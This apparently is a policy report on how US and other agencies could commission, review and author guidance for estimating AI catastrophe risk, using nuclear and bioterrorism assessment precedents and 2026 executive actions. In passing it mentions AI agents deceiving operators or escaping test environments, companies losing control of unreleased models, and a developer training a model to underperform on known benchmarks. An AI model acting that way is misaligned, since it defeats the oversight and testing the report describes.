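A risk model that passes every available check can still become outdated within months. Jackson and colleagues propose that assessors record each assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they can see which parts of the model a new event affects. For the invented ransomware model, the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to revise it |
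|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty groups carry out attacks | Police and company reports | Medium | Police break up a major group, or new ones appear |
| AI raises the chance of locking files from 0.2 to 0.3 | A trial of last year's model | Low | A stronger model or a new trial |
| Defences stay the same | None | Low | Many companies adopt a new security tool |
| Safeguards stop nobody from using the AI system | Red-team tests | Medium | Usage logs show blocked attackers |

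Someone has to watch for these changes, and the workshop's suggested sources include reports on criminals' methods, incident databases and companies' logs of how people use their models. Outside assessors usually can't see the logs, so a company might know long before they do that an assumption has failed.

New evidence should change an estimate according to how likely that evidence is under each possibility. Suppose an assessor thinks the long-run average is equally likely to be one or four near misses a year, and four occur in the first year. That result has a 1.5% chance if the average is one and a 19.5% chance if it is four, so the probability of the higher average rises from 50% to 93%. The expected number of near misses rises from 2.5 to 3.8 a year. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the estimated risk rises from 0.0025 to 0.0038 a year. The number of near misses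 is not evidence about the 1 in 1,000 figure, which needs its own entry in the record.

A yearly review alone would be too slow if a much stronger model came out months before the next review, and it could waste effort in a year when little changes. But reviews triggered only by major events would miss a series of small upgrades that together made the model far more capable. Reviews on fixed dates would catch this gradual change, provided assessors compared the current model with the last one they assessed in full.

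## What happens when an agency commissions the work from outside?

An agency may not have the staff to build, check and revise the risk models it needs. US agencies have paid outsiders to estimate the risks of reactor meltdowns, biological attacks and global catastrophes, and to study ways of analysing the risk of nuclear war. Most of these projects dealt with events that had rarely or never happened, as anyone assessing AI catastrophes must.

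### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to find out how likely a major reactor accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used limited operating data and concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, put the yearly chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. Staff thought the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

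The AEC tried again in 1972. American reactors of the type then in use had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above one meltdown in 67 reactor-years. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study part-time. Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it from day to day. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million (roughly $25 million today). Only about ten of the 60 were AEC employees.

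The team combined fault trees and event trees to trace how small failures could lead to a meltdown. In its 1974 draft, it estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that officials had expected. Most of the risk came from apparently minor events, such as small leaks, human errors and single causes that disabled several systems at once.

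The executive summary was more reassuring. It compared nuclear power with fires, dam failures, air crashes and other hazards, and concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, and gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

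Wellock traces these comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner and passionate supporter of nuclear power, who was interested in the study's public relations value. Ramey also resisted letting the team study the consequences of accidents until Rasmussen had shown that accidents were unlikely. In September 1973, almost a year before the draft came out, Rasmussen told Congress to expect results "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC had brought in an outsider for credibility, but its officials still influenced what he studied and how the public heard about it.

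### The Lewis review

By the time the final study came out in October 1975, Congress had broken up the AEC and given its safety work to the NRC. The study drew intense criticism, and after complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The seven members came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute, and held a wide range of views on nuclear safety. Lewis later wrote that the NRC's commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

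After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but were certain that the study's range of uncertainty around the probability of a meltdown was too narrow. The study's team had lacked data on many parts, had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause, and had made statistical mistakes. The reviewers could not tell whether the probability itself was too high or too low, because some errors, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise during an accident, pushed it up and others pushed it down.

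The reviewers also called the study "inscrutable", because a reader could hardly follow any calculation from start to finish. This made peer review difficult, and the study's authors had ignored or evaded some of the good criticisms they received. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no set of fault trees can be mathematically complete. They asked for reasonable assurance that analysts had omitted only small contributions to the risk, and were not convinced that this was true of fires and earthquakes.

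Experts who examined the study did not all agree about its numbers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, did its own review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and were probably too pessimistic. EPRI had an interest in that conclusion because its funders owned reactors. There may have been less disagreement that the study understated its uncertainty. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Rasmussen probably agreed it did.

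The NRC accepted the review's findings in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall estimate of accident risk reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to include the Lewis review with every copy of the study they gave out.

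Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had identified these kinds of weakness as important, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the study's findings. For more than three years, the agency had publicised the study's least reliable result, the overall risk, and neglected its most useful one, the ranking of what could go wrong. An AI agency could make the same mistake by publicising a study's total probability of catastrophe and neglecting its list of the weakest safeguards.

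### Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment

In April 2004 a presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS gave the work to Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio, and in 2006 completed the first assessment, which ranked 28 agents, 27 of them natural and one an engineered form of anthrax. Dozens of biological weapons experts estimated the probabilities of steps in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a particular target and pathogen, then obtaining the pathogen. Battelle put these probabilities into event trees and used computer models of disease to estimate the consequences.

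DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the result. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five members of the review committee, summarises the committee's objections. The main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like equipment failures or earthquakes, although terrorists choose their attacks to exploit weaknesses.

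Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance of an attack each year. Experts think there is a 60% chance that the attackers would use germ A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 40% chance that they would use germ B, which would kill 800. The expected toll is 92 deaths a year. A vaccine then cuts deaths from germ A to 100. If the 60% and 40% stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 38, so the vaccine appears to save 54 lives a year. But if the attackers learn of the vaccine and switch to germ B, the expected toll falls only to 80, and the vaccine saves 12 lives a year. An AI risk model with fixed probabilities would exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard in the same way if criminals switched methods.

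Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes each attack look insignificant, as it would have for the September 2001 attacks. This objection is weaker, because the chances of different attacks add up. If a thousand possible attacks each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1%.

The committee also complained that Battelle's disease models needed figures nobody had measured, even for anthrax, so the results looked far more precise than they were, and that officials could not easily use the tool to compare ways of reducing the risk. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) adds that mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results". The committee unanimously concluded that DHS should not build future assessments on this one.

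In *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) strongly disagreed with the National Research Council's draft. Officials admitted one mathematical error but said it had no effect on the results. They pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method adequate but incomplete. They added that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, and that the committee had barely mentioned it.

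DHS replied that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also criticised the committee's alternative model, which assumed that attackers would choose whatever caused the most harm. DHS argued that terrorists could not know this in advance, since the government's own models could not always predict the consequences. Both sides had a point, because an expert's probability can take account of an attacker's deliberate choices but still depends on the defences the expert had in mind. If those defences change, someone has to ask the expert again or model the attacker's response.

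DHS also mentioned that the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting the alternative model at conferences as the best solution. That gave DHS a reason to discount the review, but it does not make the criticism wrong. People who know enough to review such work often have their own methods.

In public, the Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. The assessments continued, but officials made little documented use of them. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), by Congress's audit agency, DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments, or roughly $3.5 million each. GAO looked at 12 plans for responding to attacks:

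| Use of the risk assessments | Plans |
|---|---|
| Directly informed the plan | 2 |
| Provided background, according to officials, with no records to confirm it | 7 |
| Not used | 3 |

Officials for two of the three plans in the last row said they had not known the assessments existed. GAO recommended written procedures on when and how to use the assessments. DHS agreed, but by April 2016 it had put the procedures on hold indefinitely, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

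### A study of methods for nuclear risk

In 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to pay the National Academies for a study of how to analyse the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. This is the closest precedent for guidance on AI risk, because Congress asked about methods. The study committee did not estimate either risk. The first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), came out more than three years after the law passed.

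The committee found little direct evidence from which to calculate the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. For some parts of the problem, analysts often have only expert judgement. Given this uncertainty, the committee was unsure that an estimate of the overall risk would help policymakers. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as how likely a radiation detector at a border crossing is to detect a certain amount of material, or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit and how often.

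It also compared nine groups of methods and concluded that each suits different purposes. Game theory can represent opponents who respond to each other, if analysts know something about what each side wants and can do. Order-of-magnitude estimates start with extreme upper and lower limits on a probability and gradually narrow them. For AI, an analyst could, for example, start with a yearly chance between one in ten and one in a billion, then look for evidence that rules out either end.

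The second report dealt partly with restricted information, so the National Academies first published an abbreviated version. In it, they said that US agencies often analyse particular parts of nuclear risk but seldom the whole. They said a good analysis starts from a decision, states its objectives, covers all the relevant outcomes and shows how the risk changes over time. They released a longer public version in 2024.

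These reports could help an agency choose a method, but comparing methods is different from writing instructions for using one. An agency that wanted guidance on AI risk would have to ask for instructions explicitly.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and FEMA gave the task to a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) that the research organisation RAND runs for DHS. Outside organisations run FFRDCs under long-term government sponsorship.

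The result was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The team covered six hazards and estimated their likelihood where they thought this was feasible. Two researchers handled AI.

| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
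| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues found little evidence from experience about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to use in its place. They thought the likelihood would depend on many factors, including people's decisions about safety and use. AI might worsen the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilise infrastructure and governments, or leave people without control over their future. They couldn't say with any confidence how much the risk was changing.

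Their caution avoided the main fault of the Reactor Safety Study, since nobody could mistake "deeply uncertain" for a measurement. But it gave FEMA neither a number to compare with a limit nor a procedure for producing such a number. They also wrote that measures to improve response and recovery were "not applicable" to AI because its pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. This is too pessimistic for some scenarios. For example, a utility can prepare to restore power after an attack on the grid whether or not the attackers used AI.

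Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the work before publication. Willis and colleagues recommended a larger, coordinated programme of federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty. They wanted governments to develop plans for risks with adequate evidence, and to adapt their planning where more research would not resolve the uncertainty. Much of the detailed work on AI risk models came out after their report, so a new commission could ask for more than they could provide.

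### The 2026 proposal for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to test frontier AI models. Under Executive Order 14409, federal agencies set secret benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which helps set the benchmarks, decides which models meet the threshold. Liu worries that nobody outside these agencies can catch their mistakes, which could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without safeguards.

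Under the proposal, the agencies would still write the benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of its federally funded research and development centres. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full records, and send a secret report on its methods and results. For each benchmark, it would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. Liu suggests four centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances.

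The Federation of American Scientists gives a starting estimate of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. A smaller pilot could come first. The staffing estimate, which Liu calls "very general and hypothetical", is as follows:

| Work | Staff-years each year |
|---|---|
| Carrying out 15 to 30 evaluations | 20–30 |
| Building secure computer systems | 12–18 |
| Writing reports | 6–10 |
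| Total | 38–58 |

The total is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress currently allows the Defense Department to assign to its FFRDCs. The continuing yearly cost works out to about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to selected partners. If every evaluation took the full 30 days, the centres would run one to three at a time on average.

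FFRDCs can take on little outside work under their agreements with the government, so AI companies would not control their income. They would be less independent of the government, because agencies that carry out the order sponsor all four centres. Liu acknowledges that they would not be perfectly insulated, but considers the arrangement a significant improvement on letting one agency both set the tests and judge the results.

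GAO has raised concerns about weak oversight of FFRDCs, contracts awarded without competition, and centres that expand beyond their original mission. Liu replies that these are problems of governance and cost, and do not significantly reduce the quality of the technical work. This only partly answers the concerns, because an agency that never compares one centre's work with another's has difficulty telling whether the work is good.

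The proposal also covers only part of a risk assessment. The FFRDCs would test capabilities but would not have to estimate the harm that might result, and outside researchers could not check the secret tests.

Liu's second recommendation is that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. Drafting by five to ten staff, public comments and consultation would cost $2.5 million, and later revisions would cost less than $1 million a year. This gives an idea of what written guidance might cost. Guidance on catastrophic risk would be harder to write, but even several times $2.5 million would be less than the lowest estimate for a year of testing.

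An agency could also create a new centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. It argues that such centres combine a private organisation's flexibility with a federal agency's sense of purpose. A Commerce centre would have no military sponsor, but the department would have to set it up and recruit staff before work could begin.

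### European and British commissions

The European AI Office has chosen ordinary contracts. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety worth about €9.1 million, divided into six lots. Five lots each covered one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The contractors' work was to include running workshops on risk modelling, building tools for evaluating models and monitoring the risks over time. The sixth lot was for software to test AI agents. The lots average about €1.5 million each, less than half of what DHS spent on each of its assessments, even though the work includes building new tools.

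The UK's AI Security Institute has relied more on grants for outside research. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it announced an £8.5 million programme on protecting society from AI risks. The first round offered £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each of about 20 projects. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, initially worth £15 million, to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

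Grants produce papers and tools, and researchers have considerable freedom to choose their questions. That freedom helps when nobody knows which method will work, but no grant holder has to combine the results into instructions for an assessor. The European contracts come closer to commissioning a method, and the AI Office could use the results when it judges companies' assessments. It would still have to check that the contractors' risk models are consistent, since separate teams might define a severe harm or a likely event differently.

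### Choosing a route

The cases give a rough idea of how the main routes compare, although none of them involved the same task.

| Route | Speed | Independence | Secret or company data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC | About two years for RAND | No reliance on AI companies' money, but close to its government sponsor | Cleared staff and secure facilities | $20–50 million a year for the proposed AI testing |
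| National Academies study | More than three years for nuclear risk | High once the sponsor has set the question | Possible, with a restricted report | Kept down by unpaid committee members |
| Competitive contract | About two years for Battelle's work | Depends on the contract and the bidder's other clients | Possible with clearances and agreements | About $3.5 million for each DHS assessment |
| Research grants | Often several years to usable guidance | High | Usually little | Up to £200,000 a project in the UK's first round |
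| Parallel teams | As slow as the slowest team | One team's errors are easier to notice | Every team needs access | The cost of each team, plus comparing them |

None of these routes gives an assessor an automatic right to see a company's models and usage records. A clearance lets someone read government secrets, but the company must still agree to share its own data, unless a law requires it to. An FFRDC may get that agreement more easily than a commercial contractor, because the company has less reason to fear that the centre will use its secrets to compete against it.

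Competition between bidders can lower the price and bring in people the agency does not know, but it can also reward overconfidence. If one bidder promises a single probability of catastrophe and another promises a wide range with an explanation, an official who wants a clear answer may choose the first. The agency can reduce this problem by scoring bids partly on how they treat uncertainty.

The AEC's experience in the 1960s is a good argument for parallel teams. Its two estimates of a major accident differed by a factor of at least 200,000. If the AEC had received only the lower one, its staff might have believed it. For AI, an agency could give two teams the same scenario and evidence, keep them apart until both had finished, and then have a third group find out why their answers differed. At DHS's average, two assessments would cost about $7 million. That would be worth spending on a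 scenario whose assessment might affect whether a company can release a model, but not on every hazard on a long list.

An agency can also combine routes over time. It could use grants to try several methods, ask an FFRDC to test the most promising ones on sensitive data, and have the National Academies or a similar body review the result. The main drawback is delay. If each stage took two years, the AI systems studied in the first stage would be long out of date when the work ended six years later, so the agency would have to overlap the stages and publish interim versions.

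### Terms of the contract

The most important term in the contract is the question the contractor must answer. If an agency wants guidance, it should ask for a procedure that another team can follow, and require the contractor to try it on a few cases, such as ransomware and an attack on a power grid. A separate team should then repeat one of these cases using only the written instructions. The contract should also name the decisions the work will inform and the officials who will make them. DHS's planners could not use some assessments because they had never heard of them.

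For each estimate, the contractor should give a range and explain how much of it rests on data and how much on judgement. Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of knowledge and not be pressed to quantify what they can't, except by setting upper or lower bounds. A contract could allow the answer "unknown" if the contractor says what evidence would reduce the uncertainty. This would prevent false precision without letting the contractor avoid every difficult estimate.

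The agency should agree to publish the results before anyone knows what they are. Otherwise it may withhold an awkward estimate, as the AEC did. The public version may need to leave out details of an attack for security reasons, but it should still include the method, main assumptions and range of results. The contract should give the contractor and the reviewers, not the agency's press office, the final say over the summary. Few politicians will read much else, and much of the damage to the Reactor Safety Study's reputation came from its summary.

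Outside review should begin before the contractor settles on a method. Lewis was asked to review the Reactor Safety Study nearly two years after it was published, and by then correcting it meant publicly backing down. Parnell and colleagues wanted DHS to set up a senior panel to guide the contractor, review its work and report to government leaders. A panel that helps to design a method may struggle to criticise it, so a few people who had no part in the design should do the final review. The contractor should answer every substantial criticism in writing, and the agency should publish the exchange with any sensitive details removed.

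Rules on conflicts of interest must cover the agency and the reviewers as well as the contractor. An agency whose job includes promoting AI might prefer a reassuring answer, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. A reviewer might favour a rival to the contractor's method. A contractor might advise companies whose assessments its guidance will help to judge, as SaferAI did when it helped to write G42's safety framework. Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave few people who know how frontier models work. The agency could instead publish everyone's interests, bar contractors from working for AI developers during the project, and prevent any one developer's former staff or rivals from dominating the review.

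Finally, the contract should pay for work after delivery. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models. Liu estimates that five years of revisions to the trusted-partner criteria could cost up to $5 million, twice as much as the first version. An agency that budgets only for the first version of AI guidance may therefore be funding the smaller part of the work. The agency should also own the risk model, data and code, as far as security and company secrets allow, so that another team can take over if the first contractor does poor work or loses interest.

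## Should a government agency write the guidance, and which one?

An agency that hires outside experts to write the guidance still has to choose the question, decide whether to adopt the answer and keep it up to date, so its officials need to understand the method. In the United States, the main candidates are NIST with its centre CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department's laboratories and a new regulator. In 2026 the White House gave the NSA the lead role in judging frontier models, while most proposals in Congress would rely on the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

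### Arguments for and against a government author

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They argued that companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. These are mainly reasons not to let companies write the rules, and they support a university writing them as much as an agency. An agency is also accountable to the public, because Congress can question its officials, cut its budget or overrule it.

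Agencies can also use secret information about threats. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to Senate Democrats said that tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. For the power grid attack, an intelligence agency may know how many foreign groups have broken into utilities' networks and how far they got, while an assessor without a security clearance has to guess. But secret information about foreign hackers would be little help in finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments, and the aide thought outside testers might be better at this.

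The most practical objection is a shortage of staff. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. One proposed remedy is a House discussion draft from June that would let NIST's AI centre hire technical experts at salaries above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

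Political pressure is harder to fix with money. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A White House that wants good news about American AI could influence what the centre studies or publishes, much as Atomic Energy Commission officials influenced the Reactor Safety Study. The informal reporting doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result.

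Critics also worry that the government will write rules before the methods are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a federal framework for AI would depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". These include ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified assessors, which the institute expects to take years to build. It worries most that Congress could cancel state AI laws at once and then wait years for the federal methods meant to replace them.

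That is a good reason to keep the state laws in the meantime, but it is a weak reason to stop agencies from writing anything. Voluntary guidance with a version number and a review date is much easier to correct than a regulation. A poor method is more likely to become entrenched when a law requires companies to follow it, because they will then build their systems and contracts around it.

### CAISSI's names, mandate and resources

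NIST's centre for advanced AI has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change followed an executive order on "super intelligence" that the White House announced on 29 September 2026. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

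The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, but the centre still tests models for dangerous abilities. The department made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre can't compel a company to hand over a model or answer questions.

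Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story, calls the centre "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. NIST released its draft on measuring uplift 16 days later, so the agency as a whole still publishes technical work. But if outsiders can't read the centre's research, they can't check whether its methods are sound or whether political pressure has affected them.

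The centre's legal footing is also weak. A commerce secretary re-established it with new priorities in 2025, and another could do so again. A bill by Senator Todd Young, S 3952, co-sponsored by Senator Maria Cantwell, would write the centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. An administration would then need Congress's agreement to abolish the centre, though it could still interfere. The law would also give the centre a better chance of keeping staff for the years that work on a risk model takes.

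### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for frontier models in its third section:

1. The Treasury, the NSA (for the Defense Department) and CISA (for Homeland Security) develop secret benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities. They consult the White House and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST's director.
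2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order names the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director among the people to consult. It doesn't name NIST's director here.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
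5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no minimum time between then and public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the section expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological virus would fall outside the definition. The order also doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a covered model might do.

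The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps. The process will miss dangerous models if a major developer refuses to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The order provides no new money and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work, including the benchmarking. Federal systems that hold details of many frontier models could attract hackers.

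### One official with two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's director both setting the standard and applying it, but the order doesn't clearly give the director both roles. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold and then says that "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director. That phrase could cover only the threshold, or also the decision on each model. A later clause says only that developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies.

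Suppose the director makes both decisions, the secret threshold is a score of 70%, and a new model scores 68%. The director could lower the threshold to 65%, which would cover the model, or keep it at 70%, which would not. Either decision might be right, but only a small group would know there had been a choice.

Regulators often both write rules and judge whether companies meet them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors, but it publishes its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The AI benchmarks are secret, and a standard clause in the order says that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. The objection is therefore strongest when one agency does both jobs in secret and its decisions can't be appealed. Outside assessors at research centres would address part of the objection by checking the test results, but the threshold would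 remain secret.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House finalised it in August. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies that join can still share their models with foreign governments.

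Executive Order 14409 accounts for only part of this secrecy. It requires the benchmarking process to be classified, which is sensible because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a criminal could learn which hacking skills the government fears most. But the order does not call for the voluntary framework to be secret. It requires confidentiality for the models that companies share, not for the terms on which they share them. The White House could publish those terms and the general method while keeping the test questions and scores secret.

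Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rules out licensing. Events soon after the order show why a developer might not feel free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reported a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

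The Commerce Department could therefore already stop a release through export law. But it had no published method for deciding when a model was dangerous enough to stop, or what a company had to show before it could resume the release. Guidance on risk assessment could have given the department and companies a common test.

The White House has since added another voluntary arrangement, an accord on AI safety that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. The White House task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

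By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Missing the date carries no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). On this schedule, the companies will hire auditors before the control standards are in place. If a company asks its auditor whether a model's risk is acceptable, the auditor will have no official American method for answering.

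### Comparing the agencies

| | Most relevant expertise | Power over AI companies | Openness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | Measurement, standards and AI testing | None; relies on voluntary agreements | NIST asks for public comments on drafts; CAISSI has stopped publishing its research | No regulatory role to defend, but exposed to pressure from the White House |
| NSA | Hacking and foreign threats | Sets the secret threshold, but companies volunteer | Low | No reliance on AI companies' money, but part of the Defense Department |
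| Energy Department's laboratories | Nuclear weapons, large computers and hazardous facilities | None | Mixed, with much secret work | Depend on government funding |
| New regulator in the Commerce Department | Would have to recruit it | Could block releases under several bills | Depends on the law | Depends on who appoints and can dismiss its head |

NIST's main advantage is that it already writes technical documents that companies use, and it asks for comments before finishing them. A company may also speak more openly to an agency that can't fine it. But NIST has spent years on AI risk without explaining how to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, and it left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile. It would probably need a direct instruction from Congress or the president to write about events that nobody has observed.

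The NSA is the best source of information on state-backed hackers, and lawmakers have considered it as an author before. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) describes a 2025 bill that would have required the agency to write an AI "security playbook". The playbook would have covered protecting American technology from foreign adversaries, a narrower subject than catastrophic risk.

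The NSA also has a stake in the models it would judge. Three days after signing the order, President Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, the Congressional Research Service notes. An agency that wants early use of a powerful model may be slow to call it too dangerous, or may prefer to keep it from everyone else. Guidance written in secret would also be of little use to state regulators, insurers and most outside assessors.

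The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's largest computers, so they could write well about nuclear threats and testing models securely. The House draft from June would have NIST and the Energy Department set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the laboratories would make better contributors than lead authors, because they know much less about software companies' daily practices and have no tradition of writing guidance for them.

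A new regulator could demand data that NIST can only request. If the guidance called for records of every attempt to misuse a model, for example, a regulator could fine a company that refused to supply them. But a new regulator would compete with AI companies for staff, and it would spend its first years hiring and writing rules. A regulator that enforces its own method also has less reason to admit the method is poor.

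On this evidence, NIST is the best lead author for a public method, with the NSA and the laboratories supplying secret estimates for particular steps. Someone assessing the grid attack could follow NIST's public instructions and take the number of capable attackers from a range the NSA had approved for release. This arrangement would work only if CAISI had more staff and published its research again. CAISI would also need protection from instructions to change a result. One such protection would be a rule that any White House comments on a draft be made public.

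### Proposals in Congress

Congress had several plans to choose from by December 2026, and they disagree about who should set standards and who should test models.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Who sets the standards | Who tests or checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
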